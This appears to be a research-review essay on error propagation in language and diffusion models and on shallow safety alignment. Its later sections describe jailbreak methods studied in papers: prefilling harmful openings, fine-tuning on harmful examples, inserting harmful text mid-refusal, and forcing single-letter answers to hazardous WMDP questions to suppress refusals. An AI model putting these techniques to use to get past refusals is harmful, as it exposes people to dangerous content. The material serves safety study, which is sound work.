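*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models fail to correct errors in their own text that they can correct in a user's. It places the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. One model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same statement appeared in its own reply, it stopped without correcting it. Tsui defines the blind spot as 1 minus the ratio of a model's accuracy after an error in its own reply to its accuracy after a user's error. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. A model with that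 blind spot that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error would reach it 28.4% of the time after an error in its own reply.

Planted errors may exaggerate the effect. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When a user presented those errors, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, though some of the misses may reflect a lack of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues report much higher figures, but from questions they designed to provoke this kind of failure.

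Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common datasets for instruction training, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that often introduce a correction. In two datasets generated by reasoning models, the median examples contained 30 and 170 such words, respectively. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of errors and corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. This roughly fits the imitation-learning results, since the original training data gave the models almost no practice in recovering from errors.

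### Models that see their own errors

A model might also make new mistakes more often after earlier ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a running sum. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to the total. Sinha and colleagues scored each update against the model's own previous total, so carrying a wrong total forward did not count as a new mistake.

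Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the history was entirely correct, many models were somewhat less accurate than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Greater size largely removed the effect of length, since models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors.

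Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct results rather than likely continuations. The second is that the models reason about each turn separately, since their written reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. Removing earlier turns also helped ordinary models, which supports the second explanation. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not eliminate the effect.

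This protection does not extend to every task. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 43 problems about shapes. Gemini was allowed up to 2,048 tokens of thinking. When the conversation already contained wrong answers attributed to the model, accuracy fell in all three, by 37% on average. The result probably differs from Qwen3's because these wrong answers were to the same question the model had to solve, whereas Qwen3 could work out each new sum without consulting its old ones. Across three small open models and six benchmarks, accuracy fell by 10% to 42% after one earlier mistake and by 24% to 62% after five.

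When seven open models had seen ten planted wrong answers to a multiple-choice science question, 75% to 99% of their own wrong answers repeated the planted one. The researchers had chosen the planted answers at random, so many were not mistakes the model was especially likely to make by itself. The larger models also reversed their usual position on controversial claims in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier answer, and in 18% when it appeared as the user's view.

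Some of the damage may come from the length of a model's history, whether or not it contains mistakes. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) hypothesizes that a model's earlier output can reduce its accuracy even when that output is irrelevant to the current problem. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that additional context made reasoning models less likely to check their work. Checking helps these models recover from mistakes, so a long history could make recovery less likely.

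The effect also depends on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports the opposite of Sinha and colleagues' result for small models without thinking. Its task used a counter that went up by a trivial amount each time, and the paper warns against applying its result to arithmetic.

AI agents carry out long tasks in many steps and save intermediate results, which can mislead them in a less visible way. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that leave out a filter or use the wrong column in a table, then build on the result as if it were correct. The final output can be consistent with every intermediate step and still be wrong. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that chose one step at a time rarely succeeded after an early mistake, and agents using beam search, which keeps several candidate sequences, rarely did either. Agents that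 looked ahead and evaluated whole sequences of actions recovered no matter where the first mistake occurred.

Better models will make fewer first mistakes, but they may not be better at recovering. *LEAD* (2026) argues that scale makes single steps more accurate but does not by itself prevent errors from compounding. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest model tested corrected only 16.7%. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are harder to find. The comparison covered only three models, one of them from 2022, so this explanation is at most a hypothesis.

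### Predictions for harmful output

If the same reasoning applies to safety, an early mistake should do the most damage in a model that cannot revise it. A model that writes "can" where it should have written "can't" can then comply in the rest of the reply. In a masked diffusion model, a mistake made early could be a word near the end of the reply. A left-to-right model cannot erase a token either, but it can retract what it has written later in the reply. How much a retraction helps depends on the harm. Correcting a false date repairs most of the damage, but if the model refuses to continue halfway through a set of dangerous instructions, the reader still has the first half.

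Training a model on its own mistakes should usually help more than changing the order of its decisions. If the risk of error is the same at all 100 steps, no reordering can improve on the worst-case bound of about 5. For a model that keeps its error rate at 0.001 after its own mistakes, and can recover from each with a loss of 3, the bound is 0.3. Reordering could do as well if a few decisions carried most of the risk and the model could postpone them. The choice between refusing and complying may be one such decision, but if the model postpones it, the words already in place will influence it.

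Parsing experiments do not show whether making easy decisions first reduces errors more than training a parser on its own sequences of decisions. Goldberg and Elhadad's easy-first parser attached 11.5% fewer words to the wrong parent than the left-to-right parser MALT, and reinforcement learning on its own sequences reduced wrong arcs in Lê and Fokkens's parser by 14.5%. These reductions are not directly comparable because they were measured against different parsers, and the easy-first parser also had access to more context.

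The source of the practice examples should matter too. Nam and colleagues trained small models on conversations with planted errors, and the models' accuracy after such errors was 43% to 60% higher than that of models given the same reinforcement learning without planted errors. The gains did not reliably carry over to conversations where the models had to correct their own successive attempts. For safety, this suggests that recovery training, which teaches a model to return to a good answer from a partly harmful one, should work best on partly harmful answers that the model itself tends to produce. A model trained only on complete refusals has had no practice recovering partway through a harmful reply.

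## When the order of decisions changes the result

If a model has exactly correct probabilities and samples one token at a time, it produces the same mix of replies in any order. This follows from the chain rule of probability. For two open positions,

p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) = p(x₂) · p(x₁ | x₂)

so a given pair of tokens has the same probability whichever position the model fills first. The same holds for a sequence of any length, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models*. The order can even depend on the model's confidence, provided that the commitment policy picks a position before the model samples a token for it. Policies that use the sampled token can add a bias of their own.

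Real systems depart from this ideal in several ways, any of which can make the order matter. Their probabilities contain errors, most decoding programs favor likely tokens instead of sampling tokens in exact proportion to their probabilities, and diffusion models usually commit several tokens at once.

### A refusal split over several words

Favoring likely tokens can reverse the outcome even when every probability is correct. In an invented example, a model has two positions to fill in its reply to a harmful request. It refuses with probability 0.6, split equally among replies that begin with "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "No", at 0.2 each. All three have "can't" in the second position. The model complies with probability 0.4, always with "Yes" in the first position and "steps" in the second.

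A greedy model, which always picks the most likely token, can comply or refuse depending on the order in which it fills positions, even with the same probabilities. For example, the first word might be "Yes" with probability 0.4 or one of three refusal words with probability 0.2 each. Working from left to right, the model picks "Yes" and must continue with "steps". If it starts with the position that has the most probable token, it fills the second position first, where "can't" has probability 0.6, and then only refusal words fit the first.

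Now suppose refusals also vary in the second position, with "can't", "won't" and "unable" at 0.2 each. The most likely token in that position is then "steps", at 0.4, so the greedy model complies in both orders. Reordering cannot help because the refusals are split among several tokens in both positions.

The table gives the share of replies that are refusals. The middle row uses a common compromise between sampling and greedy choice, which here means squaring each token's probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

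| How the model picks tokens | One refusal word in position 2, position 1 first | One refusal word in position 2, position 2 first | Three refusal words in position 2, either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sampling | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Sharpened sampling (temperature 0.5) | 43% | 69% | 43% |
| Greedy choice | 0% | 100% | 0% |

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that sharpening the probabilities of each token in turn is not the same as sharpening the probabilities of whole replies. Sharpening token by token favors tokens with several unlikely continuations, while sharpening whole replies favors tokens with a few likely ones. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a separate paper with the same main title, constructs a two-token example in which the two methods prefer different first tokens.

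The refusal example has this structure when the model starts with position 2, because "can't" leads to three replies with probability 0.2 each and "steps" leads to one with probability 0.4. Squaring the probabilities of whole replies and normalizing them would give 43% refusals in any order. The compliant reply is the most probable single reply, and the greedy confidence-first order produces a refusal only because it misses that reply.

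Researchers first described this splitting in multiple-choice tests. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) noted that strings such as "computer" and "PC" divide the probability of one concept between them, so a wrong answer can outscore the right one. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this cannot happen if the total probability of all other strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. With "Yes" and "Sorry" as the options, the other strings hold 0.4 and the gap is 0.2, so splitting can change which option wins.

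Whether a confidence-first order makes a greedy model safer depends partly on how uniformly the model words its refusals. In Wang and colleagues' test, nearly all of LLaDA's safe replies followed one pattern, so most of the probability of refusing is probably concentrated at some position. A model that refuses in more varied language may have no such position.

### Filling several positions in one step

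In the first version of the example, sampling both positions in the same step gives a refusal 36% of the time, compliance 16% of the time, and a mixture such as "Sorry … steps" the other 48%, because the two positions are sampled independently. Greedy choice always gives "Yes … can't", which has zero probability in the true distribution. More accurate probabilities would not fix this, because the example's are already exact.

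Zhang and colleagues showed the same failure on synthetic data whose true distribution they knew. They generated blocks of eight bits in which the first seven almost always determined the eighth. Sampling every bit separately from its exact probability broke that rule in close to half the blocks.

A program can remove the error by drafting all the positions at once and rejecting some drafts, but Zhang and colleagues proved that this takes at least e^C drafts on average. C is the total correlation, the sum of the positions' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. The minimum is about two drafts in the refusal example, where C is 0.67, and would be about 22,000 if C were 10.

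Practical decoders limit the errors from committing several tokens together by doing so only when each token's probability passes a threshold, often 0.9. If two tokens each have a true probability of at least 0.9, both are right at least 80% of the time, however strongly they depend on each other.

This may explain why order affected accuracy more than parallelism did in *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (Makarov, Xu and Kang, 2026), which measured the two effects separately. The researchers tested four diffusion models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with wide windows of 128 or 256 positions. Committing confident tokens anywhere in the window lowered accuracy by 3 to 46 percentage points compared with committing only from the left-most blank onward. Committing several tokens per step instead of one changed accuracy by at most two points, averaged over both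 orders.

Much of the loss came from end-of-text tokens that the model committed too early, which cut the answer short. These early tokens accounted for almost all of the loss on two models and part of it on LLaDA, but none on the fourth model. The loss was also smaller when a model used the window size it was trained with.

### When the probabilities are wrong

A diffusion model makes a separate prediction for every combination of filled and blank positions, and those predictions may not fit any single distribution over whole replies. Suppose the model in the refusal example gives "steps" a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.4 when both positions are blank, and is otherwise exact. It then refuses 60% of the time if it samples position 1 first, and 70% of the time if it samples position 2 first.

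Kim (2026), in *Path-Dependent Denoising*, measures such a disagreement as the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities for the same pair of tokens. For "Yes" and "steps" it is ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29. Repeatedly swapping neighbors can turn any order into any other, and the gap between two orders is the sum of the terms for those swaps. Kim proves that order is irrelevant for a group of positions only if every such term is zero. The paper is theoretical and reports no measurements on real models.

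In *DUEL*, Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) calculated the exact probability that LLaDA gives a text under a particular commitment policy, by replaying the policy and inserting the text's own tokens. They then answered multiple-choice questions by picking the option with the highest probability. Across six tests, accuracy averaged 58.5% in left-to-right order and 56.8% in confidence order. On the reading questions from a law school admission test, it was 65.1% and 60.2%. Both orders used the same weights and filled one position at a time, so they would have given every option the same probability if the model's predictions had been exact.

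Left-to-right order was sometimes worse. When a much smaller model filled two, four or eight positions per step, left-to-right order produced the most repetitive text, and a language model acting as judge rated that text the worst. This may be because neighboring words depend on each other especially strongly, so filling them in the same step discards more information.

### Why early uncertainty could cost more

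Zhang and colleagues derived a formula for the damage from model error. They measure the local error at each step by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities for the next position and the true ones, which is zero when the two match. For a model that fills one position at a time in a fixed order, the divergence of the whole output from the true distribution is

D = e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T

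where e_t is the average local error at step t. The average covers the contexts that the model reaches by filling in its own tokens, including wrong ones. A different order leads to different contexts, so the sum can change even though the model does not. Ross and colleagues' results on imitation learning likewise depend on the error rate in states the learner reaches itself.

To compare orders, Zhang and colleagues assume that the local error has a limit:

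e_t ≤ αH_t + λ(e₁ + … + e_{t−1}) + b

Here H_t is the entropy of the position filled at step t, α sets how much error comes with uncertainty, λ sets how much earlier errors add, and b covers everything else. If S_t is the total error up to step t, then S_t ≤ (1 + λ)S_{t−1} + αH_t + b. Each new step multiplies the limit on everything before it by 1 + λ, so by the end

D ≤ α[(1 + λ)^(T−1) · H₁ + (1 + λ)^(T−2) · H₂ + … + H_T] + constant

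The weight on step t is proportional to (1 + λ)^(T−t). With λ = 0.1 and T = 20, the first step has about 6.1 times the weight of the last (1.1¹⁹). With λ = 0, all steps have equal weight.

When the probabilities are exact, the average entropies of the steps add up to the same total in any order, so easy-first order does not reduce the total uncertainty. In the first version of the refusal example, the total is 1.33 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms). Filling position 1 first resolves all 1.33 in the first step, while filling position 2 first resolves 0.67 and then 0.66. The bound is lower for the second order because it leaves about half of the uncertainty to the second step, which has less weight.

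The argument depends on uncertain predictions also being the inaccurate ones. To test this assumption, Zhang and colleagues had a small left-to-right model write text and compared its probabilities with those of a model 14 times larger, which they used as a stand-in for the truth. The small model's error tended to rise with the large model's entropy, but their fit explained only 26% of the variation. A diffusion model also has no larger model to provide a measure of uncertainty, so it has to use its own confidence.

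The assumption worked well enough on ordinary sums of up to ten digits. Across four settings, LLaDA's aligned version solved 89% to 99% of them in confidence order. It solved 87% to 94% working from right to left, as people do when they add, and 69% to 84% working from left to right.

### Confident mistakes in long sums

*The Confidence Shortcut* tests harder cases, in which a digit depends on a carry from many columns away. In 5378 + 1624 = 7002, the units column produces a carry of 1. The next two columns each add up to 9, so they pass the carry on, and the thousands digit is 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. A model that fills in the thousands digit first has to trace the carry through both columns. If it works from the units upwards, it can work out the carry from the column immediately to the right.

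LLaDA's base version added 32-digit numbers by filling one position per step, in three different orders. Each percentage in the table comes from 200 sums, and the table's headings give the number of consecutive digit columns that pass on a carry.

| Order | Ordinary sums | 4 columns | 8 columns | 20 columns | 24 columns | 28 columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 99.5% | 95.5% | 87.0% | 97.5% | 94.5% | 91.5% |
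| Carry order (units first) | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Random | 95.0% | 87.0% | 56.0% | 53.0% | 48.5% | 48.5% |

With 28 such columns, confidence order failed on 17 of the 200 sums (8.5%) and carry order on none. In 15 of the 17 failures, the model got the digit just above the run of nines wrong. It gave these wrong digits an average probability of 0.96 and committed them while about half of the digits in the run were still blank. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would not have stopped a typical error of this kind.

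The model's errors followed a mistaken local rule that treats the carry out of a column as the carry into it. In the example above, the digits in the thousands column, 5 and 1, add up to 6 and produce no carry, so the rule adds nothing and gives 6 instead of 7. If the digits were 9 and 5, the column would produce a carry, and the rule would add 1 whether or not a carry had come in.

Local rules for guessing carries are hard to detect with ordinary tests. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so a rule that checks the three columns to the right misses the source of the carry only one time in a thousand. A model using this rule can be almost always right, and justifiably confident, except when the problem has a long run of columns that each add up to 9.

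### Training that reinforces the shortcut

Some training methods are meant to match the conditions a model will face when it fills positions in order of confidence. *The Confidence Shortcut* compares two of them with ordinary training on random blanks, using small models that learned only addition. PUMA trains a model on partly filled answers and uses the model's own confidence to choose which positions are filled. PAPL keeps the random blanks but gives extra weight to positions where the model already assigns the right token a high probability. The last two columns of the table below cover sums in which at least 28 consecutive digit positions pass a carry on.

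| Training | Ordinary sums, confidence order | Long carries, confidence order | Long carries, carry order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random blanks | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |
| PUMA | 99.9% | 90.8% | 100% |
| PAPL | 99.9% | 2.6% | 3.0% |

The PUMA model could do the calculation, but in 32.9% of the cases examined, it filled the digit above the run of nines too early, before any digit in the run. The model trained on random blanks did this in 0.2% of cases. The PUMA model's 751 early predictions all followed the local rule, which happened to give the right digit in 441 of them and the wrong one in 310. Changing the order removed the errors, whereas most of the remasking methods in the study left some.

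The PAPL model still failed on 97% of the long sums even in carry order. Its training gave the most weight to predictions that were already easy for it, and it apparently never learned to use a neighboring digit to work out a carry. With a stronger version of this weighting, it failed on ordinary sums too. A larger model did not solve the problem with PUMA either, as a version with 26 times as many parameters got 73.0% of the long sums right in confidence order.

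Confidence is a better guide when a confident prediction means the available information already determines the answer. In Sudoku, a cell with only one possible digit is easy and safe to fill, like South Australia in the map-coloring example. A model trained on random blanks filled 62.9% of blank cells correctly when it worked in confidence order, and about 58% when it followed two orders taken from a Sudoku solver. PUMA training raised the figure for confidence order to 75.3%.

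LLaDA's internal activity contained more information about which digits were ready than its confidence did. The researchers trained a simple linear score on that activity to identify positions whose carry the model could work out from the column immediately to the right. When this score chose the order, LLaDA solved 179 of 180 sums, compared with 165 in confidence order. With the same approach, the result for the small model trained on random blanks fell from 175 to 167, so it isn't a general remedy.

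### Unresolved digits earlier in the text

The same problem arises in written solutions to mathematics problems, because a later number often depends on earlier ones that are still blank. In *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 2,000 correct solutions and blanked the final answer along with 4, 8, 16 or 32 digits of the working. LLaDA and Dream then predicted the answer in a single step. For each problem and number of blanks, the researchers blanked 16 different sets of digits and added up the model's entropy over the digits in each set.

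They compared the five sets with the most entropy and the five with the least, for the same problem and the same number of blanks. LLaDA's error rate on the final answer was 24.2 to 28.6 percentage points higher with the high-entropy sets, and Dream's was 17.3 to 29.9 points higher. With 32 blanks, for example, LLaDA's error rate rose from 10.5% to 39.0%.

These figures cover only problems that the model got right with some sets of blanks and wrong with others, so the effect across all problems would be smaller. He et al. also didn't match the sets by how far the blanks were from the answer, which may account for part of the difference.

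The proposed remedy delays committing a confident token until the blanks to its left have a total entropy of at most 4 nats. On GSM8K, LLaDA got 54.59% of problems right when it committed confident tokens anywhere, 76.35% when it filled fixed blocks from left to right, and 78.92% with the entropy limit instead of blocks. Dream scored 35.56%, 81.73% and 81.88% under the same three methods. Most of the gain came from restoring a roughly left-to-right order, which fixed blocks also provide.

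Models often decide on a final answer before their reasoning. In another of He and colleagues' comparisons, holding back the final answer raised accuracy from 57.0% to 62.3%. Also requiring the numbers in each calculation to come before its result raised accuracy to 72.0%.

Tokens with the same confidence can differ in risk depending on their position. Makarov and colleagues compared equally confident tokens and recorded which ones first made an answer diverge from the model's left-to-right answer, counting only cases where one answer was right and the other wrong. Tokens committed while an earlier position was still blank caused such a divergence more often than tokens at the left-most blank, by a factor of about 8 to 15 in three models that write in blocks and 1.3 to 1.9 in LLaDA. The comparison makes the left-most blank look somewhat safer than it is, because the left-to-right answer always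 fills that position next.

A second experiment provides better evidence of cause. Makarov and colleagues reran failed answers on two of the models, changing only the step where each had first diverged from the left-to-right version. This fixed 7 to 39 percentage points more of the failures than changing a similar earlier step did.

In arithmetic, the answer depends on the working, so a model should wait to decide the answer until it has settled the working. A refusal depends mainly on the request, which is complete before the model fills any position, so uncertainty about the positions to the left may be a weaker guide to when the model should commit to refusing.

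## How the opening words settle refusal in left-to-right models

A left-to-right model usually shows within its first few words whether it will refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to the aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Each model opened with one or two stock phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I am unable", about 96% of the time. Qi and colleagues argue that safety training changes a model's behavior mainly in those first few tokens, which they call shallow safety alignment.

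### Aligned and base models, token by token

To find where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues paired each request with a harmful answer from another model. They fed the answer one token at a time to an aligned model and its base version, and compared their probabilities for the next token. The KL divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model predicted its next words much as the base model did.

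In another test, the researchers began each of the base models' replies with a refusal phrase and let the model write the rest. The table gives the share of replies that were harmful.

| Fixed opening | Llama-2-7B, base | Gemma-7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A few opening words of refusal made models without any safety training look almost as safe as aligned ones. The effect may be somewhat exaggerated, because GPT-4 judged the replies, and chat-model judges tend to rate harmful text as safe when it starts with a refusal.

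The reverse test gave the aligned Llama the first tokens of a harmful answer to continue. When the model generated its own opening, it complied with almost none of the requests. The attack success rate was 42.1% with 5 tokens supplied, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40, so the first five tokens accounted for most of the increase.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the aligned Llama's probabilities most at the first few tokens. Six training steps on 100 such examples raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%. Qi and colleagues then added a penalty that kept the model close to its original probabilities, mainly over the first five tokens. With the penalty, fine-tuning raised the rate to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it.

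The same pattern appears in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model than Llama-2 and the first Gemma. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that the divergence between its aligned and base versions fell from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to about 0.5 later on. When they penalized, at every step, the tokens that the base model favored more than the aligned one did, the attack success rate after a four-token harmful opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most of the penalized tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, so the base model's remaining influence extended beyond obviously harmful words.

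### Why training concentrates on the first tokens

Qi and colleagues point out that ordinary training provides little incentive to change a model's later predictions. People who write example refusals do not start them with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the model receives scores for its own replies, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that could receive a penalty. In the extreme case, training could reduce the probability of the first harmful token to 0 but leave the probability of the rest of the answer, given that token, at 1. The whole answer would still have a probability of 0 × 1 = 0.

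Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a proof based on the size of the training signal. When a model learns to predict a token, the usual objective raises the token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the signal at that position is 0.98. Further into the refusal, the model may already give the next word a probability of 0.99, because it has seen many refusals in ordinary text, so the signal there is only 0.01.

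Lyu and colleagues prove that if a base model is nearly certain of every token after some point in the reply, training changes mainly the tokens before that point. This holds both for training a model to imitate example replies and for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. Real models only approximate the assumption. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, for both refusals and harmful answers, but Lyu and colleagues describe values of only around 0.5. At 0.5, training still pushes on a token with half the maximum strength, so the proof explains a tendency toward early changes but probably not the whole pattern.

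Bach and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to position. In their account, early tokens receive a stronger signal because they depend on less context and influence every later prediction. Training on refusals that arrive late and unexpectedly can help distinguish the two explanations. It should have little effect on later tokens if position weakens the signal, but should work well if confidence does, because the base model assigns these refusals low probability. Training on Qi and colleagues' recovery examples, in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer, substantially increased the divergence at later tokens. This result favors the confidence explanation, though position may also contribute.

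The training method also affects how shallow the result is. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that introduces the training examples in stages. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100, averaged over three models, was 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for the staged version.

### A forced word as evidence

These explanations cover what training changes, but not why a few words influence the rest of a reply so much. One answer is that a language model continually infers what kind of text it is continuing. Most replies either refuse or comply throughout, so a word that is common in one kind of reply and rare in the other shifts the model's predictions for everything that follows.

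In an invented example, a model gives compliance a 10% chance before it writes anything. A certain first word has a probability of 0.5 if the reply complies and 0.001 if it refuses. Once that word is in place, Bayes' rule gives compliance a probability of

(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.001) = 0.0500 / 0.0509 ≈ 0.98

This is correct if the model chose the word itself, which it would do in about 5% of its replies, nearly all of them compliant. If someone else put the word there, it carries no information about which reply the model would have written, so the probability of compliance should stay at 10%. The model makes the same calculation in both cases because it conditions on the text and not on where the text came from. Each step of the calculation is valid, but it treats a forced word as if the model had chosen it.

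Qi and colleagues' results suggest how strong such evidence can be. Starting the base Gemma model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its rate of harmful replies from 85.4% to 1.0%. Under Bayes' rule, the phrase would have to be about 580 times as common in harmless replies as in harmful ones to produce that drop.

On this account, later words can outweigh the opening. Suppose the reply in the example starts with a refusal phrase that is 500 times as likely under refusal as under compliance. The probability of compliance then falls from 10% to about 0.02%. If each of the next ten tokens is four times as likely under compliance, together they multiply the odds of compliance by about a million (4¹⁰), which raises its probability to 99.6%.

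Lyu and colleagues tested this by placing a short harmful passage partway through an otherwise normal refusal. The aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B then gave harmful answers more than 75% of the time. A refusal at the start therefore offers little protection if harmful text appears later in the reply. Prateek Mittal, who worked on the 2024 paper, says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary but not sufficient.

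In Qi and colleagues' test, the attack success rate hardly rose when the harmful opening grew from 20 to 40 tokens, and it stayed below 60%. Inference alone does not explain this, because a longer harmful opening is stronger evidence of compliance and should push the rate toward 100%. The aligned Llama may have kept some resistance deeper into its replies, or some of its continuations may have been too vague for the judge to count as harmful.

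Error propagation is different because it starts with a wrong decision, which a more accurate model would make less often. In the invented example, all the probabilities are exact, so a better model of ordinary text would arrive at the same 98%. Greater accuracy would not help, because the model did not choose the forced word.

A safe model must therefore sometimes break consistency with its own text. To keep compliance at 10% after the forced word, the model in the example would have to refuse with a probability of 0.90, about 50 times the 0.018 that consistency implies. But consistency also keeps harmless replies on topic and in the same style, so training has to teach the model to abandon harmful answers without abandoning ordinary ones.

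### Cause or symptom

When a model chooses its own opening, refusal phrases would be linked to safe replies whether the opening causes the safe reply or only reflects a choice the network has already made. Qi and colleagues' experiments separate these possibilities by fixing the opening, so that the request stays the same and only the first words change. They show that an opening can cause the outcome, but not how often it does so in normal use.

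The network already carries information about refusal before it produces the first word. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B (the numbers it computes at each layer) at the end of each prompt. Using a method from earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, they subtracted the average for prompts the model answered from the average for prompts it refused to get a "refusal direction". Removing this direction from the activations made the model refuse less often, and adding it made the model refuse more often. The first words of a normal refusal are therefore at least partly a result of earlier activity in the network.

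Sampling makes refusal partly random, because the same activations give some probability to a refusal and some to another opening. Qi and colleagues obtained harmful answers to 54.9% of the requests from the aligned Llama by sampling replies under varied decoding settings, without fixing any words. In such cases the random draw probably matters more than any firm internal choice.

A model that has begun a harmful reply still seems to represent the content as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting, partway through a reply, the markers that normally open a model's turn. A linear classifier could detect harmful content from the activations at those markers. The signal grew stronger as the reply continued, and it was much weaker at the reply's own tokens. Apparently, a model can hold this information while continuing a harmful answer, without it having much effect on the next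 word. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding, cited by Epifantsev and colleagues, that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

Training can also move the words that determine refusal to later in the output. The model in *ShallowDefend* (2026) writes an assessment and then a decision before it replies. The effects of its training spread across the assessment and peak near the decision instead of at the first token. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe, so the written decision influenced the reply rather than only reporting what the network would have done anyway.

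### Answer formats that leave no room for a refusal

Epifantsev and colleagues also studied a case where the instructions, rather than a forced word, rule out a refusal. They used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each question in two forms, the original with an instruction to reply with a single letter, and an open question without the answer options.

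Both models refused some of the open questions but almost never refused the multiple-choice versions. Llama picked the correct letter about as often on questions it refused in most of its open-ended attempts as on questions it never refused. A high score on a multiple-choice test therefore shows what a model knows but little about whether it would refuse to explain it.

The researchers used a tuned lens, which translates the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token, to see at which layers each response formed. With the multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. With the open questions, the probability of a refusal word rose gradually from about layer 11 to layer 25 in Llama, a pattern that did not appear in the multiple-choice format.

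In Llama, the difference appeared before the model wrote anything. Open questions that it usually refused scored 0.11 to 0.12 for similarity to the refusal direction. The same questions in multiple-choice form scored 0.035 to 0.038, close to the score of about 0.03 for harmless questions. By the time Llama wrote the answer letter, its internal activity already looked much as it does for a harmless question, so the letter was mainly a result of that state.

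The instruction to give only a letter had more effect than the list of options. On multiple-choice questions whose open versions Llama usually refused, adding the instruction cut the probability of a refusal word from about 0.5 to 0.05. Telling the model only that it was answering a multiple-choice question left that probability at 0.34 to 0.52.

Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing a letter competes with refusing. In Llama, they switched off the ten attention heads (components that move information between positions) that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect.

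This is evidence of competition, but the recovery was small compared with the 0.5 that the model gave without the instruction. Some of the recovery may also be arithmetic, because the probabilities at one position add up to 1, so weakening the letters makes other tokens more likely. In Qwen, switching off the corresponding heads did not bring refusals back, and the result for the refusal direction was also weak. The study covers two small models and one benchmark, but the behavior is more widespread. Epifantsev and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which forced choices between harmful options increased policy violations across 14 models.

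### Who can still choose the first words

Some developers let users supply the start of a model's reply, which is called prefilling. Anthropic used to recommend it, and a July 2025 copy of its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* presents it as a way to enforce a format or skip a preamble. The software company Agno reported in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request that prefills the reply now returns an error, and developers should use instructions instead.

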